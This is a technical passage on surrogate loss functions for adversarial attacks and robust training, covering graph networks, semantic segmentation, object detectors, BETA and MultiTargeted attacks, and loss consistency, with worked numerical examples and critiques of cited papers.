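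These shares can reverse the direction of an attack. Suppose the attacker can change one number, a, by up to 1 in either direction. Raising a by 1 lowers the borderline gap by 1 but raises the already wrong gap by 1. At a = 1 the gaps are −0.5 and −5, so both predictions are wrong. Under cross-entropy, however, the pull from the wrong prediction (0.998) is stronger than the pull from the borderline one (0.378), so the attacker lowers a to −1 and ends with gaps of 1.5 and −7. This increases the total loss, but still only one prediction is wrong.

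Suppose instead that raising a lowers the gap of the borderline prediction and raises the gap of the confident one. The two hinge slopes cancel, so the attack never moves. The logistic loss has a steeper slope for the confident prediction, so the attack lowers a to −1, where the gaps are 1.5 and 3 and neither prediction has flipped. With the sigmoid, the attack raises a and flips the borderline prediction.

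### Attacks on graphs

*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) reports the same mismatch in attacks on real graphs. Cross-entropy often rose during an attack while accuracy did not change. In some runs accuracy fell over the first steps and then recovered almost to its original level, although the loss kept improving. When the attacker could change 1% of the links in PubMed, a citation network of about 20,000 papers, the attack with cross-entropy used much of that budget on nodes that the network already misclassified.

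They propose two requirements for a loss with a shared budget:

- its gradient is zero for nodes that are already wrong
- among correct nodes, its gradient is larger the closer the node is to the boundary

A greedy attack that follows such a loss flips the largest possible number of nodes under two simplifying assumptions: changing the links around one node doesn't affect the others, and the number of changes needed to flip a node grows with its margin. The proof is an exchange argument. If a plan flips one node and leaves out another that needs fewer changes, swapping them keeps the number of flipped nodes the same without adding changes. Repeating the swap turns any plan into one that starts with the nodes that need the fewest changes, so no plan can flip more nodes than the greedy attack.

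Cross-entropy does not meet the first requirement, and the hinge does not meet the second because its slope is the same at a gap of 0.5 as at a gap of 4. In the worst case, a hinge attack uses its whole budget on confident nodes and flips none of them.

Geisler and colleagues tried two replacements. Masked cross-entropy averages the cross-entropy over only the correctly classified nodes, and it meets both requirements when there are two classes. In the example above, it gives 95% of the weight to the borderline prediction and 5% to the confident one. The tanh margin is tanh(u), which the attacker minimises. It equals 2/(1 + e^(−2u)) − 1, which is a sigmoid with its temperature halved, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. In the same example, it gives the borderline prediction 99.8% of the weight.

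The next table shows their results on Cora ML, a citation network of about 2,800 papers, when the attacker could change 10% of the links. Accuracy without an attack was 82.7%. The greedy attack repeatedly changes the links with the largest gradients.

| Loss | Accuracy after greedy attack | Accuracy after PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Plain gap | 69.6% | 73.3% |
| Hinge | 70.9% | 75.1% |
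| Masked cross-entropy | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 65.3% | 66.2% |

In the greedy attack, masking the cross-entropy increased the drop in accuracy from 9.1 to 18.6 points. Under PGD, the mask made the attack slightly weaker than it was with plain cross-entropy, and only the tanh margin gave a clear gain.

### Why masked predictions flip back

The difference comes from how each attack uses the budget. The greedy attack rarely reverses a change. PGD gives every possible link change a probability between 0 and 1, and at each step it adds the gradient to these probabilities. If their sum exceeds the budget, it subtracts the same amount from all of them.

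Suppose a node is misclassified once the probability of a certain link change reaches 0.5. That probability is now 0.55, and PGD subtracts 0.02 at every step. With a mask, the misclassified node contributes no gradient to offset the subtraction, so after three steps the probability is 0.49 and the node is classified correctly again. Its gradient then returns, the node flips once more, and the cycle repeats. The hinge has the same problem because it is also flat on the wrong side of the boundary. In one reported run with the hinge, accuracy oscillated around 70%.

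The tanh margin avoids this because it keeps a gradient just past the boundary. Its slope is 0.96 at a gap of −0.2, 0.42 at −1 and 0.01 at −3. The attack therefore pushes each flipped node safely past the boundary before focusing on the others. Geisler and colleagues relax their first requirement to allow this, so the loss may reward a confident wrong prediction as long as the reward levels off.

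The point where the tanh margin levels off depends on the scale of the logits. If a defender divided every logit by ten, the gaps in the three-prediction example would be 0.05, 0.4 and −0.6. The tanh margin would then split its weight 39%, 33% and 28%, and lose most of its advantage over the other losses. If a model's logits have an unusual scale, an attacker can rescale them first, as in the attacks that adjust cross-entropy for overconfident models.

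The tanh margin also did worse than cross-entropy in some tests. Geisler and colleagues computed the link changes on an ordinary graph network and applied them to other models. On three models that combine information from neighbours in a way that resists outliers, PGD with cross-entropy left 74.5% to 76.2% accuracy on Cora ML, against 75.8% to 76.9% with the tanh margin. One possible reason is that the ordinary network and the more robust models get different nodes wrong, so some of the effort that looks wasted on the ordinary network helps the attack on the others.

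Large budgets also change the ranking. If the attacker has enough budget to flip confident nodes, ignoring them early on is a mistake. On a graph of 169,000 arXiv papers, a loss with a constant slope of 1 for correctly classified nodes and a fading slope for misclassified ones was slightly stronger than the tanh margin once the budget exceeded 7.5% of the links. Geisler and colleagues suggest that an attacker with that much budget should start with the hardest nodes, but they consider budgets above 25% unrealistic for most applications.

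### Nodes with several labels

These losses assume that each node has exactly one class. Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*, needed a loss for nodes with eleven yes-or-no labels each. Their nodes are accounts, the links are payments, and each label records whether an account belongs to a certain pattern, such as a cycle of payments that returns to its starting point. The model gives one logit z per label and answers "yes" when z is positive. If y is 1 for a true "yes" and 0 for a true "no", the gap is (2y − 1)z. The attacker minimises the average of

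1/(1 + e^(−(2y − 1)z))

over all nodes and labels. This is the sigmoid loss of the earlier table, applied to each label separately, so labels with logits near zero get most of the gradient.

Heijmans and colleagues tested the attack on a graph of 8,192 accounts and about 49,000 payments, where the attacker could redirect payments to other accounts. They measured the damage with PR-AUC, the area under the curve of precision (the share of flagged accounts that are positive) against recall (the share of positive accounts that the model flags) across all thresholds. Redirecting 10% of the payments cut the average PR-AUC from 99% to about 80%. Random redirection did less harm on almost every pattern. They compared the attack only with random changes, so the experiment shows that the sigmoid loss works but doesn't show whether it works better than a logistic loss would.

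PR-AUC also depends only on how the model ranks the accounts. Adding the same constant to every logit for one label can change many answers from right to wrong but leaves PR-AUC unchanged. A loss centred on a logit of zero is therefore an imperfect substitute for this measure. A separate experiment on simulated money laundering used the tanh margin and let the attacker redirect only illicit payments, and only to accounts already involved in crime. Redirecting half of these payments lowered the main model's PR-AUC by up to a fifth.

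### Attacks on segmented images

A segmented image can contain more than 100,000 predictions. Each input pixel can move in only one direction, so the predictions can conflict over its sign even though there is no budget of link changes to divide among them. The standard attack runs PGD on the sum of the pixels' cross-entropies. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) attributes this attack's weakness to the same imbalance as in the three-prediction example, with the pixels that the model gets most badly wrong having the most influence on the perturbation.

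The SegPGD attack (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) multiplies the loss of correctly classified pixels by 1 − λ and that of misclassified pixels by λ. At step t of T, λ = (t − 1)/(2T), so misclassified pixels have no weight at the first step and almost the same weight as the others by the last. Halfway through, λ is about ¼, which lowers the share of the already wrong prediction in the three-prediction example from 72% to 46%.

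Gu and colleagues found that keeping λ at zero works badly, because pixels that the attack has already flipped become correct again after a few steps. The masked loss on graphs fails in the same way because of the budget correction, but here the steps that flip new pixels disturb the old ones. Other fixed values of λ up to ½ weren't reliably better than plain PGD either.

Croce and colleagues propose three other losses:

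- **Masked cross-entropy** drops the wrong pixels from the sum.
- **Balanced masked cross-entropy** also divides each pixel's loss by the number of pixels of its class in the training set.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the correct label, and has a maximum value.

The Jensen–Shannon gradient on the true class's logit has size ½p(1 − p) log((1 + p)/p). With two classes, p(1 − p) is the slope of the sigmoid, and the logarithm grows slowly as the prediction gets worse. This loss therefore behaves like the sigmoid but gives slightly more weight to pixels that are already flipped. In the three-prediction example, the shares are 89%, 5% and 6%.

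The table shows results for a robustly trained model on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. Each attack ran for 300 iterations. CosPGD is another earlier attack that reweights the pixels. The last column gives the mean intersection over union (mIoU), a standard segmentation measure. Without an attack, the model had a pixel accuracy of 92.7% and an mIoU of 75.9%.

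| Attack | Pixel accuracy, ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | mIoU, ε = 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 89.0% | 77.8% | 56.6% | 26.4% |
| SegPGD | 88.7% | 74.2% | 45.3% | 15.8% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 88.7% | 73.9% | 38.6% | 15.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 89.2% | 74.0% | 31.5% | 10.3% |
| Balanced masked cross-entropy | 90.4% | 77.4% | 36.9% | 6.7% |
| Best of the last three per image | 88.6% | 71.7% | 28.1% | 5.5% |

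At the smallest budget the choice of loss hardly matters, since most pixels stay correct whatever the attacker does. At the largest budget, accuracy is 14 points lower under masked cross-entropy than under SegPGD. Croce and colleagues suggest that a strong attack pushes misclassified pixels so far past the decision boundary that they seldom return, so the loss can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many pixels stay close to the boundary, and a loss that still gives misclassified pixels some weight does better. Of Croce and colleagues' three losses, Jensen–Shannon lowered accuracy the most at 4/255.

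The loss isn't the only cause of these gains. Croce and colleagues ran their own losses with Auto-PGD and a budget that shrank from 2ε to 1.5ε to ε, while SegPGD and CosPGD used ordinary PGD. In their tests, the shrinking budget alone strengthened nearly every attack. They also applied the mask only when computing the gradient. Masked cross-entropy drops whenever a pixel becomes misclassified, because that pixel's loss disappears from the sum, and Auto-PGD would treat the drop as a failure and shorten its steps.

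### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation must fool many images at once, just as an attack on segmentation must fool many pixels. Under cross-entropy, the images it already fools dominate the gradient. A hard mask removes those images from the loss, but they may return to the correct class when the perturbation changes to fool others. A simple compromise is to drop an image only once it is misclassified by some margin. Croce and colleagues mention a targeted segmentation attack by Metzen and colleagues that similarly drops a pixel only after its confidence in the target class passes a fixed threshold.

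Capping the cross-entropy of each image has a similar effect. With two classes and a cap of 2, an image's gradient becomes zero once the gap falls below about −1.85. The cap doesn't change the 95% to 5% split between the borderline and confident images. Like the confidence parameter κ in Carlini and Wagner's attack, the cap sets how far past the boundary each prediction should go.

### Object detectors

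Sometimes the attacker cares about only a few of the predictions. An object detector proposes many boxes for each image, most of them on the background, and a loss summed over all of them dilutes the gradient for any one object. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, use attacks on a chosen object to repair backdoored detectors, and include only the boxes matched to that object in the loss. To make the object disappear, they minimise log(1 + e^(s − τ)), where s is the highest class score of a box and τ is the score below which the detector discards it. This is the logistic loss with its boundary at the detector's threshold instead of at a tie between classes.

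### Measures other than accuracy

Many tasks don't use accuracy as their score. In segmentation, the intersection over union (IoU) for a class is the number of pixels correctly given that class, divided by the number that either the model or the correct labelling assigns to it. The mean IoU (mIoU) averages this over the classes. Both pixel counts cover the whole test set, so an attacker who works on one image at a time can't optimise the mIoU directly.

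Croce and colleagues bound the mIoU instead. Leaving out the pixels that the model wrongly assigns to a class makes the denominator smaller, so the intersection over union is at most the share of that class's pixels that the model gets right. The mIoU is therefore at most the average of these shares. Each correct pixel adds 1/N to its class's share, where N is the number of pixels in the class. If "road" covers a million pixels and "bicycle" a thousand, flipping one correct bicycle pixel lowers the bound as much as flipping a thousand correct road pixels. This is why the balanced loss divides by N. At ε = 12/255, the balanced loss gave a lower mIoU than the unbalanced one but a higher pixel accuracy, so the better choice depends on which measure the attack is meant to lower.

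Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, designed a loss that works with any error measure. Let y be the correct output, ŷ the model's output and E(ŷ, y) the error measure. Let d be the model's score for ŷ minus its score for y, which is never negative because the model picks the output with the highest score. The Houdini loss is

Φ(d) · E(ŷ, y)

where Φ(d) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below d. The error measure changes only in jumps, so the attacker treats it as a constant and takes the gradient through Φ.

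Suppose a speech recogniser transcribes "turn the lights off" as "turn the light on". Two of the four words are wrong, so the word error rate is 0.5. If the wrong transcript scores d = 1 higher than the correct one, the Houdini loss is Φ(1) × 0.5 = 0.841 × 0.5 = 0.42, and its slope in d is 0.242 × 0.5 = 0.121. A transcript with one wrong word and the same d would have half that slope, so worse errors produce larger gradients. The slope of Φ falls from 0.399 at d = 0 to 0.004 at d = 3, so Houdini saturates much as the sigmoid does.

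Since Φ(d) is at most 1, the loss never exceeds the true error. An attacker who raises the loss to 0.42 knows the word error rate is at least 0.42. The bound on mIoU gives a similar guarantee, since lowering it forces the mIoU down too.

When the output is perfect, E and the gradient are both zero, so an untargeted attack has no direction for its first step. A targeted attack avoids this by setting y to the output the attacker wants and minimising the product, which stays positive until the model produces that output.

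If a segmentation's score is the sum of its labels' logits, the targeted version also masks the pixels that already have the wanted label. These pixels contribute the same logit to both scores and cancel, so only the remaining pixels affect d. In the untargeted version, the pixels that are still correct cancel, so the attack would push only on pixels that are already misclassified, as cross-entropy mostly does.

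Cisse and colleagues used Houdini to fool models for human pose estimation, segmentation and speech recognition. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), their altered recordings also fooled Google Voice, whose model they couldn't inspect.

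## Should an attacker maximise the loss that a defender minimises?

The attacker and the defender can share a loss that depends only on the margin, such as the training hinge. Cross-entropy is riskier when there are three or more classes, because the input with the highest cross-entropy may still be classified correctly even if another input within the budget would be misclassified.

In Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, the attacker maximises the same loss that the defender minimises, usually cross-entropy. This makes training a zero-sum game. Robey and colleagues argue that the attacker and defender need different losses.

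### What an upper bound guarantees

A defender can limit the error rate by lowering the average of an upper bound on the zero-one loss. An attacker who raises the bound has no matching guarantee, because it can increase without causing any misclassification.

Robey and colleagues illustrate this with two probability vectors that a model might output. With ten classes and a small offset of 0.01, they are:

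| Output | True class | Rival classes | Prediction | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 for one, 0.10 for each of the other eight | right | 2.21 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 for one, 0 for the other eight | wrong | 0.71 |

An attacker who can reach both A and B and maximises cross-entropy will choose A, which is a failed attack. An attacker who minimises the gap will choose B, because the gap is 0.095 logits for A and −0.040 for B.

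Cross-entropy can mislead the attacker only when it lies between log 2 and log K, where K is the number of classes. A correct prediction gives the true class a probability of at least 1/K, so its cross-entropy is at most log K. A wrong prediction, as shown earlier, has a cross-entropy of at least log 2. With ten classes the ambiguous range is 0.69 to 2.30, and an attacker who gets above 2.30 has certainly succeeded. With 1,000 classes the range extends to 6.91. Robey and colleagues say that the bound can be arbitrarily large while the prediction stays right, but for cross-entropy this requires increasing the number of classes.

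### A model on which the best cross-entropy attack fails

The table doesn't show that an attacker on an actual model would face this choice, so Robey and colleagues also give a linear model where the attacker does. The model takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and its logits are −x₂ for class 1, −x₁ for class 2 and x₁ for class 3. The input is (0, −1), the true class is 1, and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of 0.8.

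Changes of a and b to the two numbers give the logits 1 − b, −a and a, so the cross-entropy is

log(1 + (e^a + e^(−a)) · e^(b − 1))

Raising b always raises the loss, so the best attack uses the whole budget and has b = √(0.64 − a²). The best a then maximises log(e^a + e^(−a)) + √(0.64 − a²). For positive a, the slope is tanh(a) − a/√(0.64 − a²), which is negative because tanh(a) is less than a and the square root is at most 0.8. The expression is symmetric in a, so its maximum is at a = 0.

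The attack that maximises cross-entropy therefore moves the input to (0, −0.2), where the logits are 0.2, 0 and 0 and the model still predicts class 1. An attacker who aims only at class 3 instead chooses a = b = 0.566, which gives logits of 0.434, −0.566 and 0.566, so the model wrongly predicts class 3. The cross-entropy is lower at this adversarial example (0.920) than at the failed attack (0.970).

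Cross-entropy is higher at the failed attack because it counts both rival classes, and moving towards one means moving away from the other. The scale of the logits also matters. Doubling every logit changes no prediction, but it moves the cross-entropy maximum to about a = ±0.48 and b = 0.64, where a rival class wins. With larger logits, the smoothed maximum inside cross-entropy gets closer to the true maximum, so the two attackers choose nearly the same input.

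### Why the conflict needs three classes

With two classes, the cross-entropy of the true class is log(1 + e^(−u)), which always falls as the gap u rises. The input that maximises cross-entropy therefore minimises the gap, so finding it solves the attack exactly. The ambiguous range between log 2 and log K also disappears, because K = 2.

The training hinge, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin, is an upper bound on the zero-one loss for any number of classes. It rises as the margin falls, so if any input within the budget has a negative margin, the input with the largest hinge loss has the most negative one. An attacker can therefore maximise this loss while a defender minimises it without conflict, and being an upper bound is not a fault in itself. Cross-entropy causes trouble because it depends on all the rival logits, while only the largest of them affects whether the input is misclassified.

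Robey and colleagues' further claim that training against the cross-entropy maximiser guarantees nothing about robustness is too strong if the attacker finds the true maximum. Any adversarial example within the budget has a cross-entropy of at least log 2, so the maximum is at least log 2 whenever such an example exists. The worst-case cross-entropy divided by log 2 is therefore an upper bound on the robust error, and making it small guarantees that the robust error is small.

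Evaluating cross-entropy at the input with the smallest gap gives a tighter bound. In the linear example, the bound is 1.33 at that input and 1.40 at the cross-entropy maximum. Both guarantees no longer hold if the attacker's search misses its optimum, which can happen on any deep network.

### One attack for each rival class

The attacker can avoid the conflict by handling the rivals one at a time. For each wrong class j, the attacker solves

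maximise z_j(x + δ) − z_y(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

and keeps the best of the K − 1 results. This is the exact rewriting of the fixed-budget problem that Robey and colleagues proved, so the best value is positive whenever an adversarial example exists within the budget.

Gowal and colleagues had already built an attack this way in 2019. Their attack, MultiTargeted, targets a different wrong class in each restart of PGD. In their one-dimensional example, MultiTargeted always succeeds, while ordinary PGD with two random starts succeeds 75% of the time. Ordinary PGD's success rate falls to 25% in a harder version of the example, where fewer starting points lead to the only wrong class the attack can reach.

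Robey and colleagues' guarantee holds for any network but concerns exact maxima. Gowal and colleagues' guarantee covers gradient ascent but assumes the model is linear throughout the perturbation budget.

### MultiTargeted against ordinary PGD

Gowal and colleagues gave ordinary PGD and MultiTargeted the same number of gradient steps per image, 1.8 million on MNIST and 180,000 on CIFAR-10. They tuned PGD separately for each model and used fixed settings for MultiTargeted. The table gives robust accuracy. The last column counts an image as fooled if any of their attack variants fooled it.

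| Model | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted | All variants together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% | 88.18% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% | 44.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% | 53.05% |

MultiTargeted was stronger on both CIFAR-10 models and slightly weaker on MNIST. Gowal and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to the model being far from linear near the data. They measured how many independent directions the gradients of the logits covered at a hundred random points around test images. The CIFAR-10 models' gradients lay mostly along a few directions, as they would for a nearly linear model. On a smaller MNIST network that behaved more linearly, MultiTargeted was the better attack. On the original MNIST model, many restarts with a single loss worked better than dividing the restarts among nine classes.

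On ImageNet, a large network with extra "denoising" blocks looked more robust than the same network without them under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equal under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that an attack can reach fewer rival classes on the denoising model, so PGD from a random start is less likely to move towards one of them.

### BETA and its cost

Robey and colleagues call their version the Best Targeted Attack (BETA). It runs a standard optimiser on each rival's logit difference and keeps the perturbation with the largest result. They tested it on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models on a public leaderboard, using 30 steps and one start per class, and compared it with AutoAttack, which had 100 iterations and five restarts. Robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, a difference of at most 17 images in a test set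 of 10,000. BETA was 5.11 times faster on average.

BETA's strength probably comes mostly from its separate runs against each rival class rather than from the plain logit difference. With the same 30 steps and one restart, Robey and colleagues also ran the targeted version of Auto-PGD, which attacks each rival class separately too but uses the DLR loss. It tied with BETA on one model and was stronger on the other eight, by at most 0.13 points. The comparison doesn't include cross-entropy with the same number of steps, so it doesn't measure how much using that loss weakens an attack.

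The number of runs grows with the number of classes. At thirty steps for each rival class, MultiTargeted takes 270 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10, which has nine rivals, and would take 29,970 on ImageNet. An attacker can instead target only the rivals with the highest logits on the original image. On three of the four CIFAR-10 models that Gowal and colleagues tested, targeting the top two was enough to clearly beat ordinary PGD. But this loses the guarantee, because the one reachable class may be among those left out.

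### Does BETA training remove robust overfitting?

Robey and colleagues also trained models with BETA, in which the attacker uses the logit differences to find a perturbation and the defender then lowers the cross-entropy on the perturbed image. They claim that this eliminates robust overfitting, a common problem in which robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then falls as training continues.

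The next table compares ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. "Best" is the checkpoint that did best on held-out validation images, and "last" is the final one. TRADES and MART, two established variants of adversarial training, both used ten attack steps here.

| Training method | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | Auto-PGD, best | Auto-PGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 45.91% | 39.45% | 44.36% | 42.62% |
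| TRADES | 47.76% | 42.92% | 43.34% | 41.33% |
| MART | 48.41% | 41.55% | 45.00% | 42.90% |
| BETA, 5 steps | 43.94% | 42.56% | 41.44% | 41.02% |
| BETA, 10 steps | 45.22% | 45.00% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| BETA, 20 steps | 49.20% | 48.70% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

BETA training greatly reduces the decline between the best and last checkpoints. The BETA models lost 0.02 to 1.38 points, while the others lost 1.74 to 6.86. Saying that BETA "eliminates" the decline is a slight exaggeration, because it still lost 1.38 points with five steps.

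A defender who saves the best checkpoint gains much less from BETA. Under Auto-PGD, the ten-step BETA model's best checkpoint was no more robust than that of ordinary PGD training, and MART's was 0.7 points better. Only the 20-step BETA model beat both, with a 0.27-point lead over MART, and it needed 180 attack steps per image in each training update, compared with ten for MART.

The experiment doesn't show that the choice of loss caused the improvement, because BETA training also multiplied the attacker's computation by nine and the comparison has no PGD baseline with nine restarts. The upper-bound argument also doesn't predict robust overfitting, because it concerns how well a loss tracks errors on a given image, while overfitting is a difference in performance between training and test images.

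BETA training uses only one of the nine perturbations that it computes for each image. An appendix proposes using all of them, weighting the cross-entropy at each by e^(μM), where M is the logit difference that the perturbation achieves and μ is a constant. Robey and colleagues justify the weights with a smoothed maximum, log-sum-exp, which is an upper bound on the true maximum, although they describe it as a lower bound. The perturbations don't change, so the attack is as strong as before, but the defender's average may no longer bound the error. Suppose one perturbation succeeds with M = 0.1 and a cross-entropy of 0.74, and another fails with M = −2 and a cross-entropy of 0.13. At μ = 1 the weighted average is 0.68, just below the log 2 needed for the bound, although the image has an adversarial example.

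### Ranking models by their worst-case loss

Ranking two defences by worst-case loss can give a different order from ranking them by robust accuracy. Le and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree for every data set and every pair of models if and only if the loss is a positive multiple of the zero-one loss plus a constant that may depend on the true class.

The main step of the proof shows that such a loss must be the same for all correct predictions. If it isn't, very confident correct predictions can compensate for errors. For example, suppose two models each classify four images into two classes, and their logits stay constant within the budget, so attacks have no effect. One model has margins of 5, 5, 5 and −1, which gives a robust accuracy of 75% and an average cross-entropy of 0.33. The other has a margin of 0.5 on every image, which gives a robust accuracy of 100% but a higher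 average cross-entropy of 0.47. Similar comparisons show that all errors must have the same loss, and that the difference between the loss for an error and the loss for a correct prediction must be the same for every class.

Le and colleagues then show that, for cross-entropy, the plain gap and the DLR loss, a model that is wrong on nearly every input can have a lower worst-case loss than a model with no errors. The same holds for the two-class hinge, logistic and exponential losses. In the earlier ten-class example, a model that always produces output B for the true class is wrong everywhere and has a cross-entropy of 0.71, while one that always produces output A is right everywhere and has a cross-entropy of 2.21.

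Average cross-entropy can rank two models in the wrong order even with two classes, where the attacker's problem disappears. Suppose one model has a margin of −0.001 on 99% of images and 5 on the rest, and another has a margin of 0.001 on all of them. The average cross-entropy is 0.687 for the first model, which is almost always wrong, and 0.693 for the second, which is always right. The plain gap solves the attack on any single model exactly, but its average over a data set can't reliably rank two models either. Evaluators avoid the problem by using a surrogate only to search for adversarial examples and then counting the wrong predictions.

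Le and colleagues illustrated the theorems with CIFAR-10 models. They compared one ResNet-18 with eight other trained networks and, for each network, maximised the error and the cross-entropy separately over the same set of candidate inputs. On the full test set, one of the eight had both higher robust accuracy and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the ResNet-18.

Le and colleagues also built an extreme case for each pair of models from a single unaltered test image. One model misclassified the image but had a lower cross-entropy than the other, which classified the image and all its candidate perturbations correctly. They chose these images to show the effect, so the examples don't indicate how common such reversals are. The search that produced the candidates may also have missed adversarial examples for the second model.

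### Searching with one loss and scoring with another

The same paper applies this division of labour to attacks that limit the average perturbation size over a data set instead of the size of each perturbation. Suppose three images need perturbations of size 1, 2 and 3 to fool a model. With a limit of 1 per image, the attacker fools only the first. With an average limit of 1, the attacker can fool the first two with perturbations of size 1 and 2 and leave the third unchanged.

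Le and colleagues first collect candidate inputs with gradient attacks on surrogate losses, then divide the budget among the candidates to maximise the number of errors. The second stage is a linear program, so it can use the zero-one loss directly. An existing attack reduced the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 to 46.71% with the root-mean-square size of the perturbations limited to 8/255. Adding more candidates from the same attack and optimising the division of the budget reduced accuracy to 31.42%.

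Their own search method reduced it further, to 25.19%. Like BETA, it follows a separate gradient path for each of several leading rival classes, then uses bisection to find where the path crosses the decision boundary. Under the ordinary limit of 8/255 per image, it was weaker than AutoAttack, leaving 58.54% robust accuracy where AutoAttack left 55.54%.

### Reflected losses

An attacker might do better to raise a lower bound on the misclassification loss than an upper bound. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora obtain a lower bound for two-class networks by reflecting the logistic loss through the origin. The defender minimises log(1 + e^(−m)) and the attacker maximises −log(1 + e^m). Since the margin m is the untargeted gap u, the attacker minimises log(1 + e^u), the logistic attack loss that Carlini and Wagner had tested in targeted form.

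The reflected loss is a lower bound on the 0-1 error, but it is negative at every margin, so raising it never certifies that an attack succeeded. Adding log 2 fixes this without changing any gradient. The sum is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, and it never exceeds log 2, so it is still a lower bound on the error.

With two classes, the ordinary and reflected losses have the same maximiser, so the benefit of reflection lies in the search. On a confident correct prediction, the slope of the ordinary loss is close to 0 and that of the reflected loss is close to 1. Mianjy and Arora use this to prove that PGD converges on networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLUs, whose slope is smaller but not zero for negative inputs. The theorem assumes that some allowed input fools the network by a sufficient margin. Let g(m) = 1/(1 + e^m), the sigmoid loss, and let ν be the attack budget.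 After T steps of size η,

g(best attack) ≤ 2 · g(attack found) + 4ν²/(ηT)

The last term vanishes as T grows, but the factor of 2 remains. If the best attack only just succeeds, its g is about 0.5, and the theorem guarantees only that PGD reaches a g of 0.25. At that value the margin is 1.1 and the prediction is still correct. Mianjy and Arora can still use the bound to prove that adversarial training reaches a small robust error on linearly separable data whose margin exceeds the attack budget. In their experiments, reflecting the loss made no significant difference to the trained models' test performance.

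### The same problem outside adversarial attacks

Researchers face a similar choice of loss when they bound a reference model's error on a new kind of data. They train a second model, the critic, to agree with the reference model on the original data and disagree with it on the new data. The bound uses the difference between the two disagreement rates, called the disagreement discrepancy. Disagreement is misclassification with the reference model's prediction treated as the true class, so training the critic also requires a surrogate loss for misclassification.

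In *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove that two existing surrogates can lead to the wrong critic when there are more than two classes. One averages the cross-entropies of every class except the reference prediction. Suppose there are three classes and an input has probability 0.4 in the original data and 0.6 in the new data. The critic should disagree on this input, because it gains more on the new data than it loses on the original. But under the averaged loss, the optimal output is 0.4 for the reference class and 0.3 for each of the others, so the critic agrees. With K classes, it keeps agreeing until the input is K − 1 times as common in the new data as in the original.

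Marchant and colleagues replace the averaged loss with −log(1 − p_y), where p_y is the probability of the reference class. This equals the earlier losses when there are two classes, but with more classes it no longer forces the critic to spread the remaining probability evenly. Across 130 combinations of model and data shift, their loss found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of cases. It also raised the area under the ROC curve (where 1 is perfect detection) from 0.821 to 0.908 in a test for harmful changes in heart-disease data using ten new samples.

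They also state that minimising the new loss always leads to the best critic, for any number of classes. This can't be right for three classes, because the correct critic isn't the only one that minimises the loss. In the example, the output 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 still minimises it, because the loss depends only on p_y. If a second input has the probabilities reversed, 0.6 and 0.4, a critic that agrees on both inputs can minimise the loss exactly and have a discrepancy of zero, although the best possible value is 0.2.

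An attacker on a fixed classifier would have the same difficulty with the new loss. It equals log(1 + e^(z_y − s)), where s is the log-sum-exp of the rival logits, so it is the logistic attack loss applied to the smoothed gap. It keeps a useful slope on confident predictions but ranks inputs in the same order as cross-entropy. An attacker who minimises it would still choose output A, with a loss of 0.12, over the adversarial example B, with a loss of 0.67.

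## Does training on these losses lead to the most robust classifier?

Training on these losses does not always lead to the most robust classifier. Without an attacker, minimising the hinge, logistic or squared loss leads to the lowest possible error rate, given unlimited data and a flexible enough model. No convex loss has this guarantee when there is an attacker. The failure occurs where the attacker can make two classes equally likely, and it probably explains little of the difference between clean and robust accuracy in image classifiers.

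### Consistency without an attacker

Take two classes, cat and dog, and let s be the cat logit minus the dog logit, so the model predicts "cat" when s is positive. The margin is s on a cat and −s on a dog. Suppose many people label the same blurry photo and 60% of them write "cat". Answering "cat" is then wrong 40% of the time, which is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. A classifier that answers "dog" is wrong 60% of the time, so its excess error is 0.2.

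Training with a surrogate loss φ minimises 0.6φ(s) + 0.4φ(−s) on this photo. The loss is consistent if, for every data distribution, the error rate of any sequence of classifiers approaches its minimum whenever their average loss does. Tong Zhang in 2004, Bartlett and colleagues in 2006 and Ingo Steinwart in 2007 worked out which losses are consistent, according to *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022). A convex loss that is differentiable at zero is consistent exactly when its slope there is negative. The slope is −1 for the hinge, −½ for the logistic loss and −2 for the squared loss, so all three are consistent.

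Their proofs work one input at a time. A surrogate loss is calibrated if nearly minimizing it at an input also nearly minimizes the error there. Without an attacker, a flexible model can choose its score at each input independently, so a calibrated loss is also consistent.

### The linear and square-root bounds

Consistency is a statement about the limit. A trainer who stops early needs to know how much excess error a given excess loss allows.

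On the blurry photo, the hinge loss averages 1 at s = 0 and reaches its minimum of 0.8 at s = 1. Any score at or below zero costs at least 1, so answering "dog" has an excess hinge loss of at least 0.2, the same as its excess error. If the more common label has a share of (1 + t)/2, both numbers become t. Averaging over all inputs gives

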